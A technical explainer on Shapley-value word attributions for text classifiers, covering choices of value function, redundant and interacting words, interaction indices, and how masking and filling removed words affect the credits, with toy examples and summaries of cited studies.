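They object to the interventional function because the credits depend on how the model behaves on inputs outside its training data. Suppose a second model agrees with the toy model on every phrase in the corpus but scores 0.5 for any pair that begins with "San" and never occurs in the corpus. Those pairs are 89% of the draws when "San" is present, so the value of "San" rises from 0.1 to 0.1 + 0.89 × 0.5 = 0.545. The credits become about 0.22 for "San" and 0.68 for "Francisco". Janzing and colleagues could correctly reply that this model depends on "San", but it does so only for phrases that never occur, such as "San delicious".

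Developers can also exploit this weakness. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and co-authors, who built models that discriminated on real inputs but behaved differently on the artificial inputs KernelSHAP generates, so the explanations made the models look fair.

The conditional function avoids these inputs, but an exact calculation needs a separate distribution for every coalition, and counting texts in a corpus can't provide them all. Chen and colleagues point out that when few data points match the present features, the average may cover only the input being explained. In a long review, a coalition of ten words may match no other text in the corpus. Its conditional value is then the review's own score, and adding the remaining words doesn't change it. Analysts therefore have to estimate the distributions with another model, such as a language model that fills in the missing words.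 Chen and colleagues warn that the quality of these estimates is hard to measure because nobody knows the true conditional averages outside simulations.

Kumar and colleagues also object that, even with perfect estimates, the conditional credits depend on which features the analyst counts as players, including redundant ones. Suppose that a tokenizer splits "San" into "Sa" and "n", and that neither piece ever occurs without the other. The model and the phrase are the same as before, but there are now three players. Either piece alone raises the expected score to 0.9, and the other piece then adds nothing. Each piece adds 0.8 if it returns first, which happens in a third of the orders, and nothing otherwise, so each gets 0.27. "Francisco" adds 0.9 if it returns first and 0.1 otherwise, so it gets 0.37. The two pieces together now get 0.53, more than "Francisco", the only word the model reads.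 When "San" was a single player, it got 0.4 and "Francisco" got 0.5.

Under the interventional function, each piece in the toy model would still receive a credit of 0 and "Francisco" would still receive 0.9. Kumar and colleagues worry about what the conditional result means for fairness. If a sensitive feature has a perfect proxy, two auditors will report different amounts of influence for the same model when one counts the proxy as a separate player and the other does not.

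One way to reduce this problem is to drop the symmetry property and use only orders that put causes before effects, as in the asymmetric Shapley values of Frye and two co-authors. A fully redundant feature that is an effect of another then gets no credit and doesn't change the credit other features receive. Kumar and colleagues object that the result is sensitive to how much the analyst already knows about the causes. For words, it isn't clear what that knowledge would be. A writer who types "San" has usually already decided on "San Francisco", so the first word may not be a cause of the second.

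### What the credit is for

Chen and colleagues think the choice of function should depend on the purpose. They recommend the conditional function for finding out what information a model's predictions depend on, and the interventional function for finding out how the model computes its output. Rozenfeld, who disagrees, summarises a similar position from an earlier paper as a choice between being "true to the model" and "true to the data".

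One of their examples is a model that predicts mortality without using body mass index. The conditional function still gives body mass index high importance, because it correlates with arm circumference and blood pressure, which strongly influence the predictions. This importance score would waste the time of a developer looking for a bug, but it would be useful to someone who wants to know whether heavier people get different predictions.

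Suppose a model that screens job applications ignores "she" but marks down applications that mention netball. The interventional function gives "she" zero credit, from which a developer can correctly conclude that deleting pronouns won't remove the penalty. The conditional function gives "she" negative credit, which could alert an auditor that women receive lower scores. But the auditor can't tell from these credits that netball is the reason, because the function divides the penalty between the two words according to how well each predicts the other.

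This resolves much of the dispute, since the opponents are often measuring different things, but it doesn't answer the objection about artificial inputs. Asking how the model computes its output for ordinary text means using the interventional function, and the resulting credits still depend on the model's response to inputs such as "San delicious".

### Throwing out the impossible phrases

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, propose a compromise for this situation. The analyst draws replacements as the interventional function does, discards every combination that falls outside a chosen set Z of realistic inputs, and averages the model's score over the rest:

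$$v(S) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\,\mathbf{1}(\text{input in } Z)\bigr]}{P(\text{input in } Z)}$$

Both the average and the probability are taken over the interventional draws, and the indicator **1** equals 1 for inputs in Z and 0 for all others. In practice, a classifier trained to recognise realistic inputs is used to select which ones to keep. The model's outputs for inputs outside Z cannot affect the credits. Taufiq and colleagues also prove that, among methods of this kind with that guarantee, theirs stays as close as possible to the interventional distribution.

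The researchers compared the three functions using two features with a correlation of 0.85 and a model that used only one of them. The interventional function never ranked the unused feature above the used one, the restricted version did so for 4% of 500 points, and the conditional function for more than 30%. The researchers then changed the model's behaviour outside a region that holds 99.9% of the data. After this change, the interventional function ranked the previously unused feature higher for more than half of the points, and the restricted version for about 10%.

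The result was similar for a classifier of criminal defendants that relied only on race for realistic inputs and on two meaningless columns for all others. The meaningless columns were correlated with race, and both the interventional and conditional functions ranked one of them highest more often than they ranked race highest. The restricted version never ranked a meaningless column highest, and it ranked race highest for most defendants.

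The 4% in the first test is the method's drawback. Discarding unrealistic combinations brings back some of the dependence between features that the interventional function had removed. In the toy model, with "San" present, a strict filter that accepts only phrases from the corpus keeps "San Francisco" (10% of draws) and "San Diego" (1%), so the value of "San" is 0.10/0.11 = 0.91. If a looser filter also accepted another 19% of the draws, all scoring 0, the value would be 0.10/0.30 = 0.33.

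| Replacement words | Value of "San" alone | Credit for "San" | Credit for "Francisco" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional, no filter | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Interventional, loose filter | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.78 |
| Interventional, strict filter | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Conditional | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

With the strict filter, the compromise is almost the same as the conditional function. Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy drops most when realistic inputs are a small fraction of all possible inputs. Text is an extreme case, because almost every random combination of words is nonsense.

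Taufiq and colleagues prove that an unused feature gets zero credit if Z restricts each feature separately and never excludes a value of the unused one. A filter for realistic text can't meet this condition, because whether "delicious" is acceptable depends on whether "San" comes before it. They argue that zero would be misleading in such cases anyway, since another model can agree with the original everywhere in Z and still depend on the feature. Frye and colleagues make a similar argument for the conditional function.

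### Copies make every word look less important

Correlation can also hide a word that the model does use. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, study an outcome that depends on only one of d features, with coefficient β and a feature variance of 1. The Shapley importance of that feature is β² if the features are independent and β²/d if they are all perfect copies of one another. With β = 1 and d = 10, copying reduces the importance from 1 to 0.1, although the outcome depends on the feature as strongly as before. Measuring importance by leaving the feature out gives zero, because any copy can replace it.

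This result is about importance across a dataset, where the value of a coalition reflects how accurately its features predict the outcome, not about the score of one text. But the conditional credits for a single text shrink in a similar way. Suppose that ten words in an email footer always occur together, with a base rate of 0.1, and that a model scores an email 1 if it contains one particular word of the ten and 0 otherwise. Knowing that any one of the ten is present raises the expected score from 0.1 to 1, and the other nine then add nothing. Each word gets a credit of 0.09, so a reader who looked only for large credits would miss the footer. The ten credits add up to 0.9, but they don't show which word the model uses.

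In *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021), Verdinelli and Wasserman tried to remove the effect of correlation by asking how important a feature would be if it were independent of the others. When features are highly correlated, this requires predictions for combinations with no data, so the estimates become unreliable. In their 2023 paper, they call correcting for correlation a "Faustian bargain". Their work is on regression, but researchers who explain single predictions face the same problem, because the only way to separate two features that always occur together is to ask about cases where they don't.

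### A mask the model can see through

With a fixed mask, the analyst no longer has to choose a distribution of replacement words. This avoids the dispute if the toy model treats a mask as just another word that isn't "Francisco". Two masks then score 0, "San" followed by a mask scores 0, and any phrase with "Francisco" scores 1, so the credits are 0 for "San" and 1 for "Francisco".

But a model may infer the hidden word from its neighbours. Suppose it scores a phrase by how likely "Francisco" is to be the second word, and has learned the frequencies in the corpus. The score is still 1 whenever "Francisco" is visible, but it is 0.1 when both words are masked and 0.9 when only "Francisco" is masked. These are the four conditional values from the first table, so the credits are again 0.4 for "San" and 0.5 for "Francisco", even though the analyst masked words instead of sampling replacements.

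There is some reason to expect this from real models. Chen and colleagues list training a model to accept missing features as one way to estimate the conditional function, because such a model learns to predict as well as it can from the remaining features. Models like BERT learn to guess masked words from context before they are trained as classifiers. How much this ability affects a classifier's scores has to be measured, and it may differ between classifiers that use the same mask.

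An analyst can look for signs that the model is inferring hidden words by comparing a word's alone effect with its left-out effect. In this example, "San" has an alone effect of 0.8, because the model can infer "Francisco" from it, and a left-out effect of 0, because "Francisco" is already visible. All of the credit for "San" therefore comes from a phrase in which "Francisco" is hidden. This pattern doesn't prove that the model is inferring the hidden word, because a model that uses both words, and for which either one is sufficient evidence, would produce the same pattern.

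## Words that duplicate, complete or reverse one another in the model

Words can also share credit because of how the model combines them, regardless of their frequencies in a corpus. We can isolate this effect by using models that treat a mask as a neutral word and do not predict the word it replaces. The fixed reference is a text of mask tokens with a score of 0.

### Synonyms that share one effect

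Suppose that a model gives a review 3 points if it contains at least one of the words "great", "superb" and "excellent", with no extra points for more. If a review contains all three, whichever word is put back first adds 3 points and the other two add nothing. Each word comes first in a third of the orders, so each gets a credit of 1. If the rule also covered a fourth synonym and the review contained it, the score would still be 3 and each credit would fall to 0.75.

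If the review also contains "slow", which lowers the score by 1.5 whatever the other words are, each of the three words of praise gets a credit of 1 and "slow" gets −1.5. Together, the words of praise raise the score by 3, twice as much as "slow" lowers it. But a tool that ranks words by the size of their credit puts "slow" first, so a reader may wrongly conclude that the complaint influenced the model most. If the review had only one word of praise, that word would get 3 and rank first. With two, each would get 1.5 and tie with "slow".

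The three synonyms' credits add up to the correct total of 3, but the reader has to know that the words belong together. Changing the weights in the formula doesn't help either. The Banzhaf value, an alternative that Covert and colleagues discuss, weights every coalition equally. It credits each of three synonyms with 0.75 and each of four with 0.375, so the dilution is worse and the credits no longer sum to the score.

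Whether this sharing is a fault depends on what the credit is for. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) treats it as a fault. Its players are two models that always give the same answer, and either alone is worth as much as both. Each gets 1/2, although either could be removed without loss. *TracLLM* (2025), a method for finding the passages in a long prompt that led to an answer, benefits from the same property, because its proof relies on a responsible passage having a positive Shapley value both when any one of several passages would suffice and when the model needs all of them. An auditor needs this guarantee to find every possible cause, but it would mislead an editor looking for words to cut, since redundant words also receive credit.

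### Words that matter only together

Suppose a model gives 2 points to "thumbs up" and nothing to either word alone. Whichever word is restored second raises the score by 2. Each word comes second in half of the possible orders, so each gets a credit of 1.

The model's scores show that both words are necessary, but no test of its inputs and outputs could show that each deserves half of the points. One model might store "thumbs" and add the points when it reaches "up", while another might look up the whole phrase in a list. Both models would give every coalition the same score, so the words would receive the same credits.

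Sundararajan and Najmi show that symmetry, the requirement behind the equal split, has to be assumed. Lundberg and Lee had claimed that it follows from their other requirements. For a model that multiplies three inputs, all equal to 1, the Shapley values are 1/3 each, but Sundararajan and Najmi give a method that meets those other requirements and assigns all the credit to the third input.

Sundararajan and Najmi also examine Deep SHAP, an approximation that passes credit back through a network layer by layer. If the network multiplies the first two inputs and then multiplies the result by the third, Deep SHAP gives the three inputs credits of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Sundararajan and Najmi consider this a defect, because a network that computed the same product in another order would get different credits. Equal shares avoid this problem because they don't depend on the network's internal steps,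 but for the same reason they can't be evidence about those steps.

### Why "bad" gets no credit in "not bad"

Suppose that "not" alone scores −1, "bad" alone scores −3 and "not bad" scores 2. There are only two orders:

| Order of return | "not" adds | "bad" adds |
|---|---|---|
| not, bad | −1 | 3 |
| bad, not | 5 | −3 |
| **Average** | **2** | **0** |

"Bad" gets zero credit because it lowers the score by 3 points when "not" is hidden and raises it by 3 points when "not" is visible, and the two changes cancel. The null player property gives zero credit to every word that never affects the score, but a word that does affect the score can also get zero. Deleting "bad", for example, would change the score from 2 to −1.

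An analyst can detect this cancellation without more model calls by also averaging the absolute values of the changes. That average is 3 for both words.

When the changes cancel only partly, a word's credit can have a surprising sign. If "bad" alone scored −1 instead of −3, both words would get a credit of 1, and "bad" would appear to be praise. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that credit single words assign positive sentiment to both "never" and "fails", and masking "never" turns the prediction negative. Scoring a negation by itself is no better, because its importance comes from the words it modifies, as *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (2018) points out for "not" in "It is not heartwarming or entertaining".

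Some researchers argue that a feature should score zero only if it is irrelevant. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) constructs classifiers for which a relevant feature scores zero, and others for which an irrelevant feature has the highest score. Its proofs concern value functions that average over replacement values, but a relevant word can also score zero with a fixed reference, as in "not bad". *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes such failures to the value function and keeps the Shapley formula. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) requires a value function for which all irrelevant features, and no others, score zero.

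One such function gives a coalition the value 1 if its words guarantee a positive score no matter which other words are masked, and 0 if they don't. Adding a word can't undo a guarantee, so it never lowers the value, and the changes a word makes in different coalitions can't cancel. In "not bad", only the two words together guarantee a positive score, so each gets a credit of 1/2. But the value doesn't depend on the size of the score, so the credits would be the same if "not bad" scored 20.

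### Which question each measure answers

| Word | Shapley value | Alone effect | Left-out effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "great", "superb" or "excellent" | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| "thumbs" or "up" | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| "not" | 2 | −1 | 5 |
| "bad" | 0 | −3 | 3 |

The alone effect shows how the model would respond to the word without any others. The left-out effect shows what would happen if someone masked the word in the finished text, which is what an editor usually wants to know. The Shapley value is the word's share of the total score. "Great" has a Shapley value of 1 because it is sufficient but replaceable, and "thumbs" has the same value because it is necessary but useless by itself. The alone and left-out effects distinguish the two words, and computing both effects for a 20-word text takes only 42 model calls.

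Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, argue that left-out effects cannot be Shapley values except in a degenerate case. In one of their examples, the model needs only one of two identical parts of its input, so both left-out effects are zero, as with the synonyms. They also point out that when a coalition's value is whether the prediction is correct, removing one word can only make that word seem critical or irrelevant.

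Their examples are sound, but their general proof is invalid. They split the Shapley value into 1/n times the left-out effect and a remainder from the orders in which the word does not return last. They then claim that the Shapley value cannot equal the left-out effect if the remainder is non-zero. But in a model that adds 3 for "great" and 0 for "film", both parts are 1.5 for "great", and their sum of 3 equals the left-out effect.

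The paper's own main result is another counterexample. Attention weights determine how much each token draws on the others, and attention flow treats these weights as the capacities of a network of pipes. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that each token's outflow is its Shapley value if the tokens are in the same layer and a coalition's value is the total flow through it. In their game, removing a token always lowers the total by that token's outflow, so the effect of leaving a token out equals its Shapley value.

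The two measures are equal for a word when the change it makes if added last equals its average change in the other positions. This is true of every word in a model without interactions, but it can also happen by coincidence. For example, three words that score 0 alone, 2 in any pair and 3 together interact, but each has a Shapley value and a left-out effect of 1. If the left-out effects and the Shapley values have different sums, the two measures differ for at least one word. The left-out effects sum to 0 instead of 3 for the synonyms, 4 instead of 2 for "thumbs up", and 8 instead of 2 for "not bad".

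Duplication also affects tests that remove larger passages. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined questions about long visual documents and found that 59 of the 157 facts in one test set had copies, usually on another page. A model can still answer correctly when one copy is masked, in which case the test misses the model's dependence on the fact. The paper also checked an existing method that masks each element of a page in turn, finds the one whose removal makes the answer least likely, and discards ambiguous cases. The method kept 68% of the 115 questions whose evidence appeared once, but only 37% of the 30 whose evidence had a copy.

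### Reporting interactions as well

The main reply to these examples is that the problem lies in reporting only one number per word. An analyst can keep the Shapley values and add a number for each pair. The standard choice is the pairwise Shapley interaction index:

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\bigl[v(T \cup \{i,j\}) - v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\}) + v(T)\bigr]$$

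The bracket measures how much more word j adds to the coalition T when word i is already present. The weights average this difference over coalitions, counting every size of T equally. *KernelSHAP-IQ* (2024) explains that a recursive axiom singles out the index by requiring it to equal the credit of i when j is always present minus the credit of i when j is always absent. For "bad", the credit is 3 with "not" present and −3 with "not" absent, so the index is 3 − (−3) = 6.

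For "not bad", the formula gives the same result, 2 − (−1) − (−3) + 0 = 6. For "thumbs up", it gives 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2. For two of the three synonyms, the bracket is 3 − 3 − 3 + 0 = −3 when the third is hidden and 3 − 3 − 3 + 3 = 0 when it is visible. The index is the average of the two, −1.5.

*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) describes a natural way to separate a word's own effect from its interactions by subtracting half of each of its pairwise interactions from its credit.

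| Text | Own effects | Pairwise interactions | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| three synonyms | 2.5 each | −1.5 for each of three pairs | 3 |
| "thumbs up" | 0 each | 2 | 2 |
| "not bad" | "not" −1, "bad" −3 | 6 | 2 |

The synonyms now have a negative interaction because they overlap, while "thumbs" and "up" have a positive one because they complete each other. In "not bad", each word is negative on its own and the interaction is large and positive, which shows the reversal that could not be seen from the zero.

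*Explaining Sentiment Analysis*, from the documentation for the shapiq software library, applies a classifier trained on film reviews to "I really loved this amazing film". With masks in place of absent words, the words receive a total credit of 0.472, including 0.156 for "amazing" and 0.147 for "loved". These credits can't show whether the two words overlap or contribute separately, so the library also estimates all 15 pairwise interactions, using 50 model calls instead of the 64 needed for an exact calculation.

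Dhamdhere and colleagues looked for interactions in a hundred film reviews, using a small neural network and a vector of zeros for each absent word. In "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed", the interaction due to negation was 78% of the total change in score. In another review, which begins "A crisp psychological drama", the interaction between "crisp" and "A" was 48%, although "A" had almost no effect of its own. They interpret this as a bonus for praise at the start of a review.

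To save computation, they first selected the most influential words by their individual credits and then calculated interactions only among those. They used Integrated Gradients to select the words but mention Shapley values as an alternative. Selecting by Shapley value would discard "bad" from "not bad" because its value is zero, and the interaction that explains the zero would then not be calculated.

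### What pairs miss and higher orders add

Pairwise interactions can cancel too. Suppose a review scores 1 if at least two of three mildly positive words are present, and 0 otherwise. For any pair, the bracketed term is 1 when the third word is hidden and −1 when it is visible. Every pairwise index is therefore zero, even though no word can raise the score alone. Dhamdhere and colleagues use this majority rule to argue against the index.

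They also object that the index inflates large interactions. Suppose three words add 1 point each and earn a joint bonus of 9 when all are present. The index assigns 4.5 to each pair, for a total of 13.5, which is more than the bonus itself. After the subtraction, each word's own effect is −0.5, although each word alone adds 1.

Their alternative, the Shapley-Taylor index, starts from the effect each word has alone, and its values must sum to the total score. It gives each pair 3 points in the bonus example and 1/3 of a point under the majority rule. For the three synonyms, it gives each word 3 and each pair −2, while the older index gives 2.5 and −1.5. *shapiq* (2024), the paper on the software library, describes another option, which chooses the values that best predict the coalitions' scores. An analyst who reports interactions so has to state which index they come from.

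Reporting interactions of every order removes the ambiguity. The synonyms then get 3 for each word, −3 for each pair and 3 for the group of three. *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games* (2025) points out that one can recover the score of every coalition from such a list. But the list has as many numbers as there are coalitions, so it doesn't summarise their scores. The same paper cites evidence that high-order interactions barely exist in explanations of single predictions, which would make it reasonable to report only the lower orders.

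In at least one language model prompt, a larger group of words seemed to interact. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model, an altered trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people. Asked whether it is true that "You should not pull the lever", the model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. The two occurrences of "trolley" were the most harmful words according to their individual Shapley values. Kang and colleagues also found a negative four-way interaction among those two words, "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. This is more informative than attributing the error to "trolley" alone, though it is a single example.

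### Finding interactions in long texts

A review of 300 words has 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million groups of three. Computing an exact interaction index for even one pair takes as many model calls as computing exact Shapley values. Methods that list every possible group are therefore impractical at this length. Kang and colleagues put the limit of earlier software at about 20 inputs.

SPEX handles about 1,000 inputs by assuming that only a few groups of them matter. It chooses which words to mask using an error-correcting code, the kind that lets a receiver reconstruct a message from a noisy signal. A decoding algorithm then works out which groups of words account for the changes in score. In a question-answering example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction was between exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary. The method can fail if many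 groups matter. It takes about 20,000 model calls for 100 inputs.

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number of calls about tenfold. They score randomly masked versions of the text, train a set of decision trees to predict the scores, and read the interactions from the trees. This works well if large interactions come with smaller ones among the same words. In tests on reviews and image captions, dropping one word from a leading interaction left another leading interaction more than 80% of the time. "Not bad" fits this pattern only partly. Its average score is −0.5 whether "bad" is visible or hidden, so the effect of "bad" appears only after a tree splits on "not".

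Both groups judged explanations by how well they predicted the model's score when random words were masked. They used R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. On reviews of 256 to 512 words, ProxySPEX had a higher R² than a linear model with one coefficient per word. Butler and colleagues also report that SHAP had an R² below zero in the earlier experiments.

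R² can be negative even when the Shapley values are exact. For the three synonyms, adding up exact credits predicts a score of 1 for "great" alone, but the model gives it 3, and R² over all eight coalitions is −0.90. Sampling error probably lowers R² further for long reviews. Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Residuals*, propose measuring the part of the game that single-word credits leave out, as a warning against relying too much on those credits.

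The most recent of these methods, ProxySHAP, computes the Shapley interaction index itself for inputs with thousands of features. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) also fit decision trees, but derive a fast exact formula for the trees' interactions. Across 54 datasets, including text, their estimates had lower errors than those of ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, a regression method that needs many more samples.

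The formula is exact for the trees, which only approximate the language model. Thies and colleagues can correct for the difference with the scores they have already sampled, but the correction adds noise. For groups of k words, the variance of the correction can grow in proportion to nᵏ⁻¹ divided by the number of samples, where n is the number of players (here, words). They therefore recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 players, or when the number of samples is far greater than nᵏ⁻¹. In a 300-word review, nᵏ⁻¹ is 300 for pairs and 90,000 for groups of three. With fewer samples, an analyst who wants three-way interactions has to rely on those of the trees, which may differ from the language model's.

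## How text classifiers respond when words are removed

The toy models in the previous sections either treat a mask as a neutral word or predict the hidden word from known frequencies. A trained classifier may do neither, so researchers have to measure how its output changes when words are missing. Shapley values depend heavily on this change because most coalitions leave out many words.

When a word is added back to a 20-word review, at least five other words are still missing for 15 of the 20 equally weighted coalition sizes. Texts with so many words missing are rare or absent in a classifier's training data. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, note that models like BERT usually have only 12% or 15% of tokens masked in their initial language training. Ordinary fine-tuning, the further training that turns such a model into a classifier,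 uses no masks, so the model is likely to lose what it learned about them.

### How damage gets into the credit

Suppose that a classifier adds up word scores and then adds an amount d(k) that depends only on how many words, k, are missing. By linearity, each word's credit is the sum of its credits under the two parts. The second part treats all n words alike, so by symmetry and efficiency each word gets an equal share of it:

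$$\frac{d(0) - d(n)}{n}$$

If masking all 20 words of a review lowers the score by 2 points only because the text looks broken, each word gets an extra 0.1 points of credit, which makes neutral words look slightly positive. The classifier's reactions to partly masked texts cancel out, so this extra credit depends only on how it reacts to the intact text and the fully masked one.

The effect of damaging the text by removing words no longer cancels out if the damage changes how the classifier scores the remaining words. Suppose a classifier gives "truly great film" 3 points for "great", but only when at least two of the three words are visible. Otherwise, it treats the input as noise and outputs 0. If "great" is restored first, it adds nothing, and whichever word is restored second adds 3. The Shapley credits are 2 for "great" and 0.5 each for "truly" and "film", which contribute only by helping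 the text reach two words. Leaving out one word at a time would instead give effects of 3 for "great" and 0 for each of the others, because two words would always remain visible.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, explain why this matters even if the credits correctly describe the model. Sara Hooker and co-authors had argued that when accuracy falls on damaged inputs, nobody can tell whether the cause is the missing information or the unfamiliar input. Hase and colleagues reply that for one trained model the cause is clear, because replacing the words changed the prediction. A different model that had seen damaged texts in training might have reacted differently.

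Hase and colleagues object that the explanation misleads its readers. People expect a word's importance to reflect what the model learned from its data. But the model's response to inputs it wasn't trained on depends largely on its random starting weights, the order of the training examples and the settings its designers chose. Hase and colleagues call such explanations "socially misaligned", a term from earlier work for explanations that convey a different kind of information than people expect.

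Their example is a BERT model that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. Masking the word leaves a lone mask token, which is not in the dictionary. Two training runs could both give "good" a score of 0.9, while one gives the mask 0.3 and the other 0.7. The Shapley value of "good" would then be 0.6 in the first model and 0.2 in the second, although both learned the same sentiment for the word.

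### Five ways to remove the same words

Hase and colleagues also measured how much accuracy classifiers lose under five replacement rules. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model, with ten random seeds on each of two datasets. SST-2 contains film reviews labelled positive or negative. SNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the model decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens. They removed the same tokens under every rule, so any difference in accuracy between rules came from the rules themselves.

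The first rule hid the removed positions from the model's attention. The second replaced each removed token with a mask token, the third deleted the tokens and closed the gaps, and the fourth set their embeddings to zero. The fifth, marginalization, filled the removed positions with words drawn from a language model and averaged the classifier's predictions over the fillings.

The two rules that preserved accuracy best were hiding positions from attention and using the mask token. The table shows the accuracy gap between the better of these two and the third-best rule.

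| Model and dataset | Largest gap in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI | 1.61 |
| RoBERTa, SNLI | 5.48 |
| BERT, SST-2 | 2.42 |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 4.72 |

With BERT on SST-2, zero vectors did up to 10.45 points worse than mask tokens. Marginalization was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best rule, even though it was the only one of the five rules designed to produce natural text.

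That result is surprising. If the classifier gave the true probability of each label and the language model filled the gaps with the right frequencies, marginalization would give the best possible prediction from the remaining words. The loss of 10 points therefore suggests that the fillings, the classifier's response to them, or both were far from this ideal. Analysts who estimate a conditional value function with a language model also rely on accurate fillings and accurate predictions from the classifier.

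Hase and colleagues measured accuracy and did not compute Shapley values. Credits depend on the model's score, which can change without changing the predicted label, and therefore without changing accuracy. If masking half a review lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.95 to 0.55, a two-class model is still right, but there are 0.40 points of credit to divide. Two rules with equal accuracy could therefore give different credits. The accuracy gaps show that the choice of rule affects the model's output, but they don't show how many words would change rank or sign.

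### Training on damaged text

Hase and colleagues' main remedy is to include damaged texts in the classifier's training. For each example in a batch, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. They tested this with BERT on SNLI, using every rule except marginalization, which required too much computation. Accuracy on damaged texts rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between the rules almost disappeared. With 80% of the tokens removed, however, hiding positions from attention still outperformed zero vectors by 2.23 points. On complete texts, models trained this way lost an average of 0.7 points of accuracy across six datasets.

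Training on damaged text also changed a measure closer to word importance. Hase and colleagues searched at random for the words whose removal would most lower the model's confidence in its prediction. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, removing the words they found lowered confidence by an average of 56 points in ordinary BERT models and 32 points in models trained on damaged text. They suggest that confidence is easier to push to an extreme when the input is unfamiliar. Some of the words' apparent importance in the ordinary models may therefore have come from the unfamiliarity of the damaged text.

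Madsen and colleagues developed a similar method for RoBERTa and tested it on 16 datasets. They leave half of each batch intact and mask a random share of the tokens in the other half, with every share from 0% to 100% equally likely. The paper does not compute Shapley values, but the method suits them well because their formula also gives every coalition size equal weight. The models took about twice as long to train but lost no accuracy on complete texts. On one artificial reasoning task, training the larger model failed in up to three of five runs.

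Madsen and colleagues also test for a bad response to the reference input by masking every token, which leaves only the length of the text as information. A sensible model should then do at least as well as always guessing the most common label. Models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than that, while models trained on masked texts reached that level.

This training also makes the reference input easier to interpret. If 60% of the training reviews are positive and a review's length doesn't help predict its label, a model that has learned to handle fully masked reviews should give them a probability of about 0.6 of being positive. The credits for a review that scores 0.9 then sum to about 0.3, which is how much its words raise the probability above the base rate.

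But training on masked text brings back the dispute about correlated words. To predict the label of a masked text, the model has to use whatever the visible words reveal about the hidden ones. "San" can then get credit for predicting a hidden "Francisco", as in the earlier example where the model could infer the masked word. An analyst who wants unused words to get zero credit would have to accept either this or the response of a model that wasn't trained on masked text.

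Retraining helps someone who will deploy the retrained model, but not an auditor who has to explain a classifier already in use, because the retrained model is a different classifier.

### Filling the gaps with a language model

Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, had taken a much more favourable view of filling gaps. They began with the sentence "It's also, clearly, great fun", which their classifier rated positive with a probability of 0.979. Replacing the second comma with padding lowered this to 0.890. In the base-2 log-odds they used, the comma's credit is about 2.5, although it conveys almost nothing about the film.

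Their method replaces one token at a time with every word that BERT considers plausible in that position, and averages the classifier's output, weighting each word by its probability:

$$p(y \mid x_{-i}) = \sum_{w} p(y \mid w, x_{-i})\, p(w \mid x_{-i})$$

Here x₋ᵢ is the text without token i, y is the predicted label and w is a possible replacement. The token's credit is the difference in log-odds between the original prediction and this average. This amounts to a left-out effect under a conditional value function. To save time, Kim and colleagues skipped replacements with a probability below 0.00001.

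In 500 explanations, words that human annotators had marked as neutral received an average credit of 0.053 with this method and 0.175 with zero replacement. Kim and colleagues also tested the rankings on 700 reviews by replacing the highest-ranked tokens, up to 20% of the text, and measuring how quickly the predicted probability fell. The average area under the probability curve, which is smaller when the probability falls faster, was 0.497 for their method, 0.517 for the unknown-word token and 0.528 for zero replacement.

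Kim and colleagues removed one token at a time to compute credits, while Hase and colleagues removed at least a fifth of the text and measured accuracy. Kim and colleagues compared their method only with replacing tokens by zero vectors or the unknown-word token. They left out the mask token, one of the two best rules in the later study, because a classifier never sees it during fine-tuning. Their method could therefore beat zero vectors in their own study and still do worse than the mask token in the later one.

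The test also had a problem, because Kim and colleagues used BERT to replace words both when computing the credits and when judging them. In *Double Trouble* (2021), Pham, Bui and colleagues repeated the comparison and added credits computed by deleting each word. They judged both sets of credits with two versions of the test, one that replaces the removed words with BERT's suggestions and one that deletes them. The table gives the area under the curve, where lower is better. e-SNLI is the SNLI dataset with explanations written by people.

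| Dataset and test | Credits from BERT filling | Credits from deletion |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2, test fills gaps | 0.492 | 0.507 |
| SST-2, test deletes words | 0.473 | 0.424 |
| e-SNLI, test fills gaps | 0.282 | 0.333 |
| e-SNLI, test deletes words | 0.391 | 0.251 |

Deleting words and filling the gaps each score better when the test removes words in the same way. To avoid this bias, Pham and colleagues removed the highest-credited words from the training and test data, retrained the classifier and measured how much accuracy it lost. Deletion did slightly better in one of six comparisons, and the other five showed no statistically significant difference. The study found no evidence that filling the gap gives better credits than deletion when only one word is missing.

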